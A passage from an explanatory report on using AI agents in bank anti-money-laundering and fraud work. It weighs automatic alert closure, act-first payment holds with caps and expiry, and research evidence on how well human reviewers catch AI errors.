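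*Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance* (Axelsen, Licht and Damsgaard, 2025) gives a more detailed public account of an automated system. The researchers built a prototype over eight weeks with a Danish start-up that was applying for a licence to offer crypto services. The prototype's agents check new customers, investigate alerts and draft reports to the authorities. The design does not assume that a person will take part in every decision, and compliance officers would mainly handle exceptions and oversee the models.

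The team tested the system on 816,227 trades in game-related digital collectibles on the online marketplace OpenSea. Fixed rules scored the trades and produced 3,055,724 alerts, because one trade could raise several alerts about both the buyer and the seller. In one example, a new account had traded back and forth with the same seller for a month, always for about $60 to $65. The system identified this as possible wash trading, in which people trade with each other to fake demand, and drafted a report for the authorities.

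Compliance staff compared sample outputs with the Danish authorities' template for a good report and found the outputs useful. Axelsen and colleagues did not measure how accurately the system detected crime, test it in a larger live operation or obtain a regulator's acceptance. When they applied a general risk threshold, the system escalated few cases. Most of the alerts may have been harmless, or the threshold may have been too high. The evaluation cannot show which, because it did not include a set of cases whose true status someone had checked.

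The paper also estimates that the system could cut the work of reporting by more than 98%. The estimate compares an industry figure of about two hours per report with the prototype's time of under a minute, but nobody timed the human oversight that the system would still need. The paper further estimates that a gaming company with 450,000 alerts a year would need more than 480 staff to handle them manually, but this assumes that every alert takes as long as a full report. At 20 minutes an alert, the company would need about 80 staff.

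Axelsen and colleagues suggest that six to eight people could provide oversight with the prototype. If those people reviewed every alert, they would have at most two minutes for each, so in practice the AI would have to settle most of them. Axelsen and colleagues still conclude that replacing human oversight entirely is unrealistic for now.

### Can a missed report have a price?

Critics may object that the rule puts a dollar value on missed reports, which can't be priced. A missed report might concern tax evasion or a trafficking ring, and the duty to report has no exception for crimes that are too expensive to find.

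Supporters can reply that every bank already puts a price on missed crime, at least implicitly. A bank that sets an alert threshold, or allows 20 minutes for a review instead of an hour, accepts that it will miss some crime to save money. The formula makes that choice explicit. For example, in the samples US Bank tested below its caps, at least 30% of alerts led to a report. At $40 a review, leaving such alerts unread would make sense only if a missed report cost less than about $170.

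The reply is convincing about budgets, but it does not give the right value for L, and the cut-off depends heavily on L. The table keeps the example's other figures and assumes that reviewers of the sample miss nothing.

| Cost of a missed case | AI may close alerts below | Closures to re-examine, with no missed case found |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 1% | 300 |
| $50,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| $500,000 | 0.01% | 30,000 |
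| $5 million | 0.001% | 300,000 |

In the last row, few banks could collect enough evidence to show that the AI was safe. That is a good reason to send alerts about terrorist financing or sanctions evasion to a person regardless of their score, as the trade-surveillance agent does with alerts about restricted securities. For ordinary structuring, a bank that cannot agree on an exact value can use the highest value its managers find plausible and check whether any alerts still qualify.

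The legal objection is harder to answer. If the AI closes an alert when the bank's own records gave reason to suspect the customer, the bank may have broken the reporting rules. A low average error rate shows that the system is reasonable, but it doesn't excuse a breach in an individual case.

### Criminals who learn the cut-off

Launderers who keep their deposits under $10,000 could also learn what makes an AI close an alert. If word spread that an insurance policy counts as an explanation for cash deposits just below the limit, a launderer with a shop could buy one. Alerts with that explanation would keep their low scores even as a larger share of them became reportable. Another of the four Hong Kong banks had this problem with its older rules, which flagged single suspicious transactions. Criminals avoided those rules by spreading their schemes over several steps, products and countries.

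An AI's risk score is harder for criminals to learn than a published threshold, because customers never see the score. But a gang with 50 accounts can try different transaction patterns and see which accounts the bank questions. Human reviewers have a similar weakness, since criminals can learn which excuses they accept.

Random sampling helps because nobody can predict which closures a person will re-examine. Suppose a launderer's account triggers 20 alerts in a year, the AI closes them all, and the bank samples 5% of its closures. There is about a 64% chance that a reviewer will see at least one of them, although the reviewer may still miss the crime. The bank could improve the odds by sending every third alert on the same account to a person. It should also compare recent samples with older ones, because a rising error rate in one type of alert may mean that criminals have learned how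 to get those alerts closed.

### One error, thousands of closures

An AI that misunderstands insurance policies will repeat the mistake in every similar case until someone notices, and reusing software across AIs makes this worse. Hsu and colleagues warn that when a bank builds many agents on one platform, a fault in a shared component would appear in all of them at once.

Starling's case shows how long such an error can last, although the flaw was in ordinary screening, not in an AI that closed alerts. Until early 2023 the bank screened customers against only part of the UK sanctions list, according to The Paypers. It also had no formal way to test its screening systems. It grew from about 43,000 customers in 2017 to 3.6 million in 2023. The FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, fined Starling £28,959,426 for its screening failures and for opening accounts for high-risk customers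 after it had agreed not to. Having a person approve every closure would not have fixed the screening, because the names missing from its list never raised an alert.

A bank cannot shift the blame for a repeated error to its software. Raymond Chan, who oversees enforcement and anti-money-laundering work at the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), said the authority would never accept blaming a machine as an excuse for a control problem, according to The Standard's *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA* (2026).

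The rule treats each missed case as a separate $50,000 loss, but a regulator may punish 100 identical misses far more severely than 100 unrelated ones. The overall error rate can also hide repeated misses. Suppose the AI accepts any insurance certificate without checking who issued it. Alerts closed this way make up 0.5% of closures, and one in ten is reportable. They add only 0.05 percentage points to the overall error rate, so the bank could still pass its 0.1% test even though this group's error rate is 100 times the cut-off.

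A random sample of 3,000 closures would include about 15 of these alerts, of which perhaps one or two would be reportable cases. The bank should therefore investigate every missed case it finds for a common cause, even when the overall rate looks acceptable. It can also cap the number of alerts the AI closes in a day, to limit how many an error affects before the next check. Once a reviewer spots one forged certificate, the bank can search the recorded reasons for every closure that relied on an insurance policy, suspend the AI's authority over that type of alert and have people reopen the cases.

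## The case for letting AI act first and reviewing afterwards

Waiting for a person's review can cause harm, and a reviewer who approves everything only adds delay. In either case, supporters of a third view would let AI act immediately within fixed limits and have people review its actions afterwards.

Banks already handle card fraud this way. When a shopper taps a card, a model scores the purchase and approves or declines it within milliseconds, too fast for a person to review the decision first. A shopper whose card is wrongly declined can usually pay another way, then tell the bank that the purchase was genuine. That reply serves as the review, since the shopper knows whether they made the purchase. Blocking the card is a bigger step, because it stops every later purchase until someone lifts the block.

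Acting slowly can also cost customers money. In October 2023 a fraudster took ₹202,000 from an Indian customer's account. The customer told his bank within 24 hours, but a freeze on the fraudster's account saved only ₹62,131. The Indian Express' *Man loses Rs 1.39 lakh in cyber fraud* (2026) reports that a consumer commission ordered two banks to repay the rest. The commission found that the customer's bank had been slow to alert the fraudster's bank, which had not properly verified who held the account.

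### Ten seconds for a euro payment

Some payment laws leave no time for a person to approve a payment first. The European Union's Instant Payments Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024), requires an instant euro payment to reach the recipient's account within ten seconds of the payer's bank receiving the order, at any hour. Banks in the euro area have had to offer customers such payments since 9 October 2025. If the payer's bank receives no confirmation within ten seconds, it must immediately restore the payer's account as if the payment had never happened.

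In practice, software can send the payment or refuse it, but it cannot hold the payment while an analyst phones the customer.

Sanctions screening had the same problem, and the regulation deals with it by changing when banks check. Screening every transfer flagged a very large number of payments, most of them harmless, and banks rejected flagged instant payments because nobody could check them in time. Article 5d now requires banks to screen their own customers against the EU's asset-freeze lists at least once a day, and immediately after any change to those lists. They must not check the payer or payee against the lists during an instant payment. If a customer shares a name with someone on a list, an analyst can therefore compare dates of birth before the customer next tries to pay anyone.

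Despite the ban on checking each payment, banks may still do these checks to comply with money-laundering law, other types of EU sanctions, or sanctions imposed outside the EU framework. Daily screening would be a poor substitute for fraud checks, because a customer who was safe yesterday may be following a fraudster's instructions today.

### Up to four business days in Britain

British law gives banks longer. A bank must normally pass on a payment by the end of the next business day. HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) extends this to the end of the fourth business day after the bank receives the order. The extension applies if the bank suspects that someone other than the payer has committed fraud, typically by tricking the payer into sending money. The rule covers sterling payments within the UK, but not card payments that the shop initiates.

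The bank must establish reasonable grounds for its suspicion by the end of the next business day. It may use the delay only to contact the payer or someone else relevant, such as the police, to decide whether to make the payment. By the same deadline, it must tell the payer about the delay, the reasons and anything it needs from them, unless telling them would be unlawful. It must also cover any charges or interest the payer incurs because of the delay, whether or not the payment goes through.

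The rule does not require a person to approve the delay. Software could pause a payment within seconds, and staff would then have until the end of the next business day to establish the grounds. The FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) says that an unusual payment is not necessarily suspicious and that suspicion needs an objective factual basis. Banks should consider their fraud software's assessments, but a high score that nobody can explain would be a weak basis for suspicion by itself. The FCA also expects a bank to release a payment as soon as it is satisfied, rather than wait until the fourth day.

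### When a hold does more good than harm

Whether to hold a payment depends on the chance of fraud, the loss the hold would prevent and the harm it would do to a genuine customer. If these are p, F and H, holding is worthwhile when:

pF > (1 − p)H

Holding a payment with a 5% chance of fraud and a preventable loss of £8,000 prevents £400 of loss on average. But 19 in 20 such payments (95%) are genuine, so a hold is worthwhile if H, the average cost of holding a genuine payment, is below £400 ÷ 0.95, or about £421.

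The harm grows with the length of the hold. Suppose the owner of the hardware shop sends £8,000 to a new supplier for stock she needs by Saturday. The table uses invented figures for the harm to her.

| Planned length of hold | Harm if the payment is genuine | Hold is worthwhile if the chance of fraud exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | £4 | 0.05% |
| One day | £100 | 1.2% |
| Two days | £250 | 3% |
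| Four days | £900 | 10% |

At a 5% chance of fraud, the bank could justify a two-day hold but not a four-day one, because the longer hold would make the owner lose her Saturday sales. The harm from a hold often increases sharply when a deadline passes.

F depends on both the size of the payment and the chance that somebody discovers the fraud in time, since otherwise the hold doesn't prevent the loss. If the bank's enquiries uncover 70% of frauds, F falls from £8,000 to £5,600, and the highest acceptable harm falls to about £295. If nobody investigates, the hold mostly postpones the theft. Acting first therefore makes little sense unless the bank has staff ready to review the hold.

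A hold can pass the test and still be unlawful. A hold on a £200,000 payment would pass at a 0.21% chance of fraud if the harm were still £421, but such a low chance would hardly give a bank reasonable grounds for suspicion.

The bank's costs also give it a reason to hold too many payments. Since October 2024, UK payment firms have had to reimburse many victims of this kind of fraud, so they bear much of F. They bear less of H, because the FCA's guidance limits their liability to charges and interest and excludes wider losses such as a missed investment. If a wrongful hold does £421 of harm but costs the bank only £30, the bank saves money by holding any £8,000 payment with a fraud risk above 0.37%. At that level it would stop about 270 genuine payments for each fraud, compared with 19 at a risk of 5%.

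The official case for the rule also gave little weight to H. The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC) scrutinises the British government's impact assessments. The RPC's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) gives a net benefit of £87.7 million, of which £86.3 million goes to payment firms, which would reimburse fewer victims, and £1.4 million to customers. These sums add up to the total, so the Treasury subtracted nothing for delays to genuine payments, though it did discuss the risk in words. The committee also rated the plan for monitoring the rule's effects as weak.

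The Treasury's estimate of how many payments would raise a possible fraud alert was also uncertain. It first estimated 16 to 27 million, then corrected a spreadsheet error and revised the range to 2.7 to 16.4 million, or 0.04% to 0.24% of payments. The consumer group Which? supported the rule but stressed in its *HMT consultation on delaying payments where fraud is suspected* that banks must avoid impeding legitimate payments.

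### Limits on what the AI may do alone

The case for acting first applies only to actions the bank can undo, such as declining a purchase or holding one payment, and not to closing an account or filing a suspicious activity report. Even a hold is only partly reversible, because the bank can release the money but cannot undo a deadline missed during the hold. The AI should therefore take the smallest step that prevents the loss, holding the suspicious payment instead of freezing the whole account.

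Holds need a cap, just as automatic closures do. Hsu and colleagues list controls that include limits on the value of an agent's transactions and on how many it can make in a given time. A bank could let its AI place 200 holds a day, if that is the most its staff can review. When the AI reaches the cap, someone should find out whether the model is faulty or the bank is under attack. Otherwise the cap would work like US Bank's alert caps and let fraud through because the bank was short of staff.

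Each hold should also expire automatically unless a person renews it and records why. Expiry protects genuine customers when the bank falls behind on reviews, but it also releases fraudulent payments that nobody has examined. The deadline should be long enough for a review, and the bank should track how many holds expire without one. Reviewers should prioritize holds by how quickly delay causes harm as well as by fraud score. A payroll due at noon may need attention before a riskier payment that can wait until tomorrow.

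The customer needs a way to object that reaches a person. The FCA thinks banks will probably need to offer real-time human contact, such as a phone line or branch staff. An objection often contains the evidence that settles the case. The shop owner in Leeds might send the supplier's invoice, or mention that the supplier "changed its bank details" by email that morning, which would suggest fraud.

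Finally, the system needs a tested safe state. This is harder to choose for payments than for a single card purchase, because if the fraud model crashes, releasing every payment helps criminals, while stopping every payment could leave a whole town unable to pay its bills. The bank could reasonably fall back on a few fixed rules, such as holding only large payments to new recipients, and call in staff. It should test this by switching the model off.

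### Why a bounded system may be safer than a supervised one

Hsu and colleagues argue that an autonomous system with a tested safe state may be safer than one with an unreliable human fallback, because people who monitor a competent system tend to become slow and approve by reflex. They may then not notice when something goes wrong. Caps, expiry and rollback (automatically undoing a change) still work when nobody is paying attention.

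Two hypothetical banks have systems that each try to freeze the accounts of 100 innocent customers in a year. At the first bank, a supervisor stops 40 of the freezes. The other 60 last five days each, until the customers get through to someone, so customers lose 300 days of access in total. The second bank has no supervisor, but every freeze expires after one day. If no reviewer wrongly renews one, its customers lose 100 days in total. The first bank's customers would lose fewer days than that only if its supervisor stopped more than 80 of the 100 freezes.

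The comparison favours the second bank partly because the first has no expiry rule, but a bank could have both an expiry rule and an attentive supervisor. The example also leaves out the criminals whose accounts the second bank unfreezes after a day. Hsu and colleagues offer no measured comparison. They say evidence for such a system should include how it halts dangerous actions, limits damage, preserves important data, rolls back changes and recovers.

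Their argument also applies only where the bank can specify a safe limit in advance, as it can for a one-day hold. For the hardware shop's cash deposits, as for most money-laundering alerts, there is nothing urgent to stop. An exception would be an outgoing transfer that might put suspected criminal money beyond reach.

### When banks freeze the wrong customers

In a well-documented case, Bank of America automatically froze unemployment benefits without adequate review. The bank issued the prepaid cards on which several US states paid benefits. During the pandemic, thieves stole the identities of genuine cardholders, and other criminals claimed benefits and then falsely reported errors on their cards to get more money. According to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's statement *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement*, the bank replaced reasonable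 investigations with a faulty fraud filter.

The bank used the filter from 28 September 2020 to 8 June 2021 to investigate cardholders' reports of errors, according to the CFPB's order (2022). FinTech Futures' *US regulators fine Bank of America $225m for "botched disbursement"* describes the filter as a simple set of flags that automatically triggered a freeze. Reporting a theft could therefore cause a cardholder to lose access to the account.

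The CFPB alleged that the bank froze the accounts of thousands of legitimate cardholders, according to NAFCU, a trade body for US credit unions. The CFPB also alleged that the bank made it hard for them to undo the freeze and referred them to a California agency that the bank knew was overwhelmed. According to JD Supra's *CFPB Fines Large National Bank*, the bank neither admitted nor denied the allegations, but had to compensate customers and pay penalties of $100 million to the CFPB and $125 million to the OCC.

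Supporters of acting first can fairly say that this system lacked the safeguards they want. The filter decided alone, and customers had no effective way to object. But the bank also faced a surge of fraud and too many cases to investigate quickly, which are the conditions that make acting first attractive. A bank that can't keep up with approving actions beforehand may not keep up with reviewing them afterwards either. An automatic expiry would have helped because it doesn't depend on staff getting to the case.

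Court cases in other countries show how the harm from a freeze builds up, but people ordered those freezes or their origin is unclear, so the cases provide no evidence about AI's accuracy. In Ludhiana, India, HDFC Bank kept a man's salary account frozen for nearly three years because police linked one ₹2,038 payment to fraud. He said it was a loan repayment. Hindustan Times' *Consumer panel pulls up bank for freezing customer’s account for 3 years* reports that a consumer commission thought the bank could have restricted only the ₹2,038. The commission ruled on 25 September 2026. By then, according to Free Press Journal's *Bank Account Flagged Over Cyber Fraud, Will All Your Money Be Frozen?* (2026), India's central bank had proposed freezing only disputed funds in such cases and giving customers 20 days to show that a transaction was genuine.

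Even a small hold on an account can be wrongful. *SBI ordered to pay Rs 40,000 after freezing Rs 9,000* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that the State Bank of India had to pay ₹40,000 in compensation and costs because it could not show adequate grounds for freezing ₹9,000 in a police officer's account. An AI that places holds should record its grounds at the time, so that the bank does not have to reconstruct them for a court.

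These cases cannot show how often banks mistakenly hold genuine customers' money, because most people never sue. The most useful figure would be the share of held payments that banks later release. The FCA expects British banks to record whether each delayed payment went through or was refused, along with the reasons, the value and the length of the delay. Publishing such figures would show whether banks' estimates of p are realistic.

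### When the bank cannot explain

A customer can best answer a suspicion if the bank reveals it, but the bank is sometimes not allowed to. Suspicious activity reports are confidential so that suspects do not move their money, destroy evidence or warn others. Telling a customer that the bank has filed a report, or giving a reason that makes this obvious, could be "tipping off".

Under the British rule on payment delays, for example, a bank should explain the risk to a customer while it suspects that the customer is a fraudster's victim. If its enquiries lead it to suspect that the customer is involved, it should stop explaining, according to the FCA's guidance. An innocent customer may then notice only that the bank has stopped answering questions. The bank also has a reason to be vague with everyone, because if it explained every other hold, customers who got no explanation would know they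 were under suspicion.

Without communication, a temporary measure can last a long time. *Frozen or stolen?* (Place, 2026) describes a precious-metals dealer in San Diego who is suing Bank of America. He alleges that the bank closed his account with about $50,000 inside and that he still could not get the money 18 months later. Neither AI nor a suspicious activity report is known to have been involved.

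A route to object may also be unusable in practice. A Ukrainian pensioner living in occupied territory said her bank restricted her accounts, would not explain why and told her to visit a branch, which she could not reach. Her pension was her only income. sud.ua's *Bank blocked pensioner's accounts from TOT due to suspicion of fraud* reports that Ukraine's Supreme Court criticised a lower court for overlooking that the bank had only restricted her services, not ended the relationship. That distinction is important in law, but it made little practical difference to her because she could not get to a branch.

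Banks can reduce the problem without revealing a report. They can ask for an ordinary document, such as the supplier's invoice, and have someone who did not place the hold compare it with the confidential file. They can also set a deadline that does not depend on what the customer knows. If the bank suspects fraud against the customer, the hold can expire at the deadline. If it suspects that the money is criminal, releasing it automatically could break the law, so the officer responsible for money-laundering reports should have to decide the case by the deadline instead.

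## Does human review catch the AI's mistakes?

The three views make different assumptions about reviewers. Requiring a person to approve every action makes sense if reviewers usually notice the AI's mistakes. Letting the AI close low-risk alerts makes more sense if reviewers catch more mistakes when they have fewer cases to read. The case for letting the AI act before review is strongest where waiting for approval adds delay but reviewers catch few mistakes.

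All three assumptions concern the catch rate, the share of the AI's wrong proposals that reviewers notice and correct. If the AI makes N proposals, a share e of them are wrong and the catch rate is c, then:

errors that escape = N × e × (1 − c)

An AI that handles 10,000 cases and gets 2% wrong makes 200 errors. Reviewers who catch 60% of them find 120 and miss 80.

Reviewers can also overturn correct proposals. If they wrongly reject 1% of the 9,800 correct ones, they add 98 errors, leaving the bank with 178 instead of the 200 it would have without review. If they wrongly reject more than about 1.2%, review creates more errors than it removes. These totals weight all errors equally, but a wrong closure usually does more harm than a needless escalation, so a bank can accept several needless escalations for each wrong closure it prevents.

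### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias, or trusting a machine too readily, can lead reviewers to miss real misconduct or to see misconduct where there is none. A reviewer of money-laundering alerts may approve closing an alert without opening the transactions. In staff surveillance, *Do regulators now expect firms to monitor communications using AI?* (Gelb, 2024) warns of a tendency to believe that a flagged message is real misconduct because an automated system caught it.

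In the formal model in Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a better AI can lead to worse decisions overall because people have less reason to make an effort as the AI improves. In the example above, halving the AI's error rate to 1% would halve the number of errors that escape review, to 40, if reviewers stayed as careful as before. But if their catch rate fell from 60% to 20%, 80 errors would escape, the same number as before the AI improved.

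### The evidence up to 2024

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the combined systems, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, as they do when a bank's AI recommends an action and an analyst approves it.

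People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, a medium to large effect. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. This gap was slightly larger, at 0.27, in tasks where people chose among set options, such as closing or escalating an alert.

People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment, people correctly spotted 55% of fake hotel reviews, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In the same experimenters' test with bird photographs, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI.

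This supports human approval for alerts that investigators judge better than the AI does, and weakens the case for it for other alerts. To find out which alerts investigators judge better, a bank has to test people and AI on the same cases. Results also varied widely around the average, and most of the experiments predate the language-model agents that banks now use.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examined 41 policies and argued that they rely on people to oversee algorithms effectively, without good evidence that people can. According to Green, automation bias persists even after training, people often make decisions worse by overriding algorithms, and official promises of oversight create a false sense of security. His argument is a reason not to treat an analyst's signature as a safeguard in itself. It does not show that a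 bank's reviewers must fail, since a bank can measure how well they perform.

Reviewers can also override the AI too often, as well as defer to it too much. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, reports that judges often override algorithms. In one trial, they followed a risk tool's recommendations only 70% of the time. But some judges outperformed the algorithm, so a bank that banned overrides would lose the contribution of its best reviewers.

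### Newer experiments

There seems to be no published experiment on how often people catch an AI's errors in money-laundering alerts. The closest match is *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), which studied debt cases in court where the defendant had not responded. As with alerts, a reviewer has to search a long file for specific facts and decide whether it meets a legal standard. The AI in the study recommended a finding on each legal requirement and cited the passages it relied on.

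In a randomized experiment, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, with or without the AI. Students with the AI were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 25.9% less time. They caught most of the AI's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students would have avoided. Defects that should have blocked a judgment altogether were too rare to support a firm conclusion. Students with the AI rejected nine of 11 cases with such defects, and those without it rejected eight. Students with the AI also wrongly rejected 9% of good cases on those grounds, compared with 18% for students without it.

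The same researchers audited 92 requests that the court itself had handled. Six had defects that should have blocked a judgment, but the court had rejected none. Its staff spent about four minutes on each case, whereas the students had up to ten minutes, a checklist and 80 minutes of recent training. The cases also differed, so the results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a catch rate measured in an experiment may not hold in routine work.

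The type of error also matters. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial for the FCA in which 8,860 UK adults were asked to accept or challenge five credit decisions, three of them wrong. Everyone saw the same applicants and outcomes, but the researchers randomly varied the explanation. One group saw a description of the data available to the algorithm. The group with the fullest explanation also saw which factors mattered and the exact rule the algorithm applied.

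| Error in the credit decision | A similar error in the shop's case | Caught with the data description | Caught with the fullest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used incorrect data | AI counts another customer's deposits | 92% | 93% |
| Relied too much on one fact | AI closes the alert solely because of the insurance policy | 77% | 59% |
| Ignored a relevant fact | AI never looks at the card sales | 51% | 31% |

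Participants could check the first error against the applicant's profile. To catch the others, they had to question the algorithm's reasoning, and knowing the rule may have led them to check whether the algorithm had followed the rule instead of whether the rule made sense. The groups given more explanation were also more confident that they could challenge a wrong decision, although they were worse at it. The participants were consumers rather than trained reviewers, and they were imagining themselves as the applicant.

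Two further experiments suggest that AI's answers help people least when the AI is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 items on which an AI had low confidence. Showing people the AI's two leading answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on items the AI had got right. On items it had got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), the odds of being right were less than half as high for raters who saw a wrong AI judgment with evidence and reasoning as for unaided raters. Raters who saw other help but no judgment did not do significantly worse than unaided raters.

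A persuasive argument can therefore be a hazard. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) examined an agent that could depart from a fraud model's score and explain why. The agent's coherent rationales created misplaced confidence and did not indicate better judgment.

### What lending adds

Studies of lending are more encouraging, and they involve people doing their real jobs. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment with staff who evaluated loans using an algorithm. Lu told ASU News (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026) that the algorithm was already very accurate and that the gains came from a fairly small set of corrections. Staff made the best corrections when the algorithm's stated reasons seemed to contradict each other. Showing staff those reasons made their overrides more accurate but not much more frequent. Too much disagreement made decisions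 worse.

Lu and Zhang also found in *1 + 1 > 2?* that loan evaluators at an Asian microloan company made better decisions when they had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations. This seems to conflict with the FCA trial. The results may differ because professional evaluators know what a sensible explanation looks like and can compare the machine's explanations with the rest of the file.

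People also add more when they know something the AI doesn't. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that loan officers improved on an AI's recommendations more when they had gathered soft information, meaning facts that are hard to put into a database, and less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that contextual information improved professional radiologists' performance on average, but AI predictions did not. An analyst who can phone the hardware shop's branch may therefore be a much better check than one who sees only the file the AI has read.

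*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), a study conducted with a large European savings bank, found that the quality of AI-generated investment advice did not suffer when a banker could change it.

### How far these results carry over

Reviewers of a bank's alerts probably catch a smaller share of the AI's mistakes than participants in the experiments did. People tend to miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, and a bank's AI might be wrong in one case in 50, whereas three of the five decisions in the FCA trial were wrong. The experiments also last only hours, too short to show how reviewers' behaviour changes over months. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research on Kentucky judges who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then returned to their earlier habits. A bank's reviewers could instead gradually start approving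 everything.

Lenders also get feedback that alert reviewers usually lack. They eventually learn which borrowers default, but reviewers seldom learn which alerts were wrongly closed, so they have little chance to find out which kinds of AI proposal to distrust.

Investigators, however, have more experience than students and consumers. *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026) found that crime analysts often cross-checked the AI's suggestions using their traditional methods. The evidence gap also extends to research on AI oversight in general. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most empirical studies in this area as controlled tests of artificial checking tasks. These studies can help a bank predict which errors its reviewers will miss, such as omissions, but the bank has to measure its own catch rate for the escape formula.

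### What approval logs can show

Hsu and colleagues suggest starting with the approval log to see how long reviewers take, how often they edit a proposal and how often they reject one.

Review time is useful mainly for finding reviews that were too quick to be real. Nobody can read the shop's deposits, card sales and insurance policy in six seconds. But a long review time doesn't show that the reviewer was thorough, because they may have left the case open while doing something else. Edits can also mislead, because some only correct punctuation. The bank should count only edits that change a fact or the outcome.

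A low rejection rate proves nothing alone, as some arithmetic shows. If o is the share of correct proposals that reviewers wrongly overturn, then:

rejection rate = e × c + (1 − e) × o

In the opening example, this gives a rejection rate of 2% × 60% + 98% × 1%, or about 2.2%. A perfect reviewer of the same AI would reject 2%. Someone who rejected one proposal in 50 at random would also reject 2%, but would catch about four of the 200 errors. The Los Angeles court's rejection rate of zero might have looked like a sign of good applications until the researchers reread the files.

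It is better to log which records the reviewer opened. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), reviewers checked drafts, 30% of which contained an error. When they had been told that the rate was 3%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases. When they knew the true rate, they always looked something up and no wrong figure got through. Across the whole experiment, reviewers always corrected the error if they opened a line that exposed it, and 16 errors got through when they didn't. The reviewers may have been simulated by a language model, so people's rates could be quite different. Still, a bank can easily check whether its analysts opened the transactions before approving a closure.

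### Planting errors

Hsu and colleagues propose measuring the catch rate directly by planting wrong proposals among the real ones. The bank could take an old case in which investigators established that the customer was structuring deposits, disguise it, and attach an AI recommendation to close it. The case then enters the ordinary queue. If a reviewer approves the closure, the software intercepts it before it takes effect and records a miss. The reviewer should learn the result afterwards, since they will get little other feedback.

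If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 72%. Suppose the reviewers also caught 120 real errors that month. If they caught 60% of the real errors, there were about 200 in total and they missed about 80. They missed about 46 if the rate was 72%, and about 140 if it was 46%. With 200 planted errors and the same 60% catch rate, the interval narrows to between 53% and 67%.

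This works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Easy ones, such as an obviously wrong name, would overstate how well reviewers catch real mistakes. Based on the FCA trial, the bank should include omissions, such as a recommendation that ignores card sales, and report their catch rate separately. It should also keep planted cases rare. Fifty among 10,000 would hardly change what reviewers expect, but adding fifty to a team's 300 monthly alerts would make one case in seven a test. That team would have to spread the planted cases over a year or more.

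A senior investigator can recheck rejected proposals to measure how often reviewers overturn correct ones, which planted errors do not show. In the example, reviewers reject only 218 proposals a month, and the recheck would find that the AI had been right in 98 of them.

Staff should know that tests happen, but not when. In tests of communications surveillance, the bank should invent both the messages and the employee, because a fabricated accusation could keep harming a real trader's reputation after the test.

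### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

An AI's recommendation cannot influence a decision that an analyst records before seeing it. *ContextBuddy* (2025), a study of tools for security-alert analysts, cites research in which delaying the recommendation reduced over-reliance. According to the same research, analysts, particularly experienced ones, may then give a correct recommendation too little weight.

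The extra staff time depends on what else the bank withholds from analysts. In the earlier staffing example, if analysts have to gather the evidence themselves, each review goes back up from eight minutes to 20, and the bank needs 24 reviewers instead of ten. Having analysts do this for a random tenth of alerts would take only about 200 extra hours a month, or one or two more reviewers, and the bank could compare the results with the rest.

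A less demanding option is to show reviewers the evidence but hide the AI's verdict. ContextBuddy presents evidence for and against each explanation of an alert without recommending one. *Human-AI Complementarity* gives some support for this approach, since wrong AI judgments misled raters most when they came with supporting arguments. But hiding the verdict also removes the help it gives when the AI is right, which is most of the time. The approach seems best suited to serious alerts and those where the AI's confidence is low.

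### Written reasons

Many banks would require reviewers to write down why they agree with the AI. None of the experiments above tests whether this helps reviewers catch more of the AI's mistakes. If writing each explanation took two minutes, 10,000 alerts a month would require about 333 hours, more than two reviewers' time. Reviewers could also just paste in the AI's explanation.

Giving people more AI-written analysis does not necessarily help them catch an AI's mistakes. *From Text to Trust* (2025) found that adding a language model's analysis to another AI's predictions did not significantly change how often people accepted wrong predictions or rejected right ones, whether they saw the analysis all at once or in steps.

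Requiring reviewers to name the record that settled the question is more promising. For the shop, the reviewer would cite the insurance policy's expiry date and the card sales for the same weeks. The court assistant made such checks easy by linking each recommendation to a passage in the file. Its largest gains came on requirements where people had to search many pages for a fact, so the benefit may be smaller when a case depends on whether an explanation is plausible.

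### Smaller queues

Green blames some weak oversight on workload, saying in Hindi's *Green* (2025) that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. A bank can reduce the load by hiring more reviewers or sending them fewer cases.

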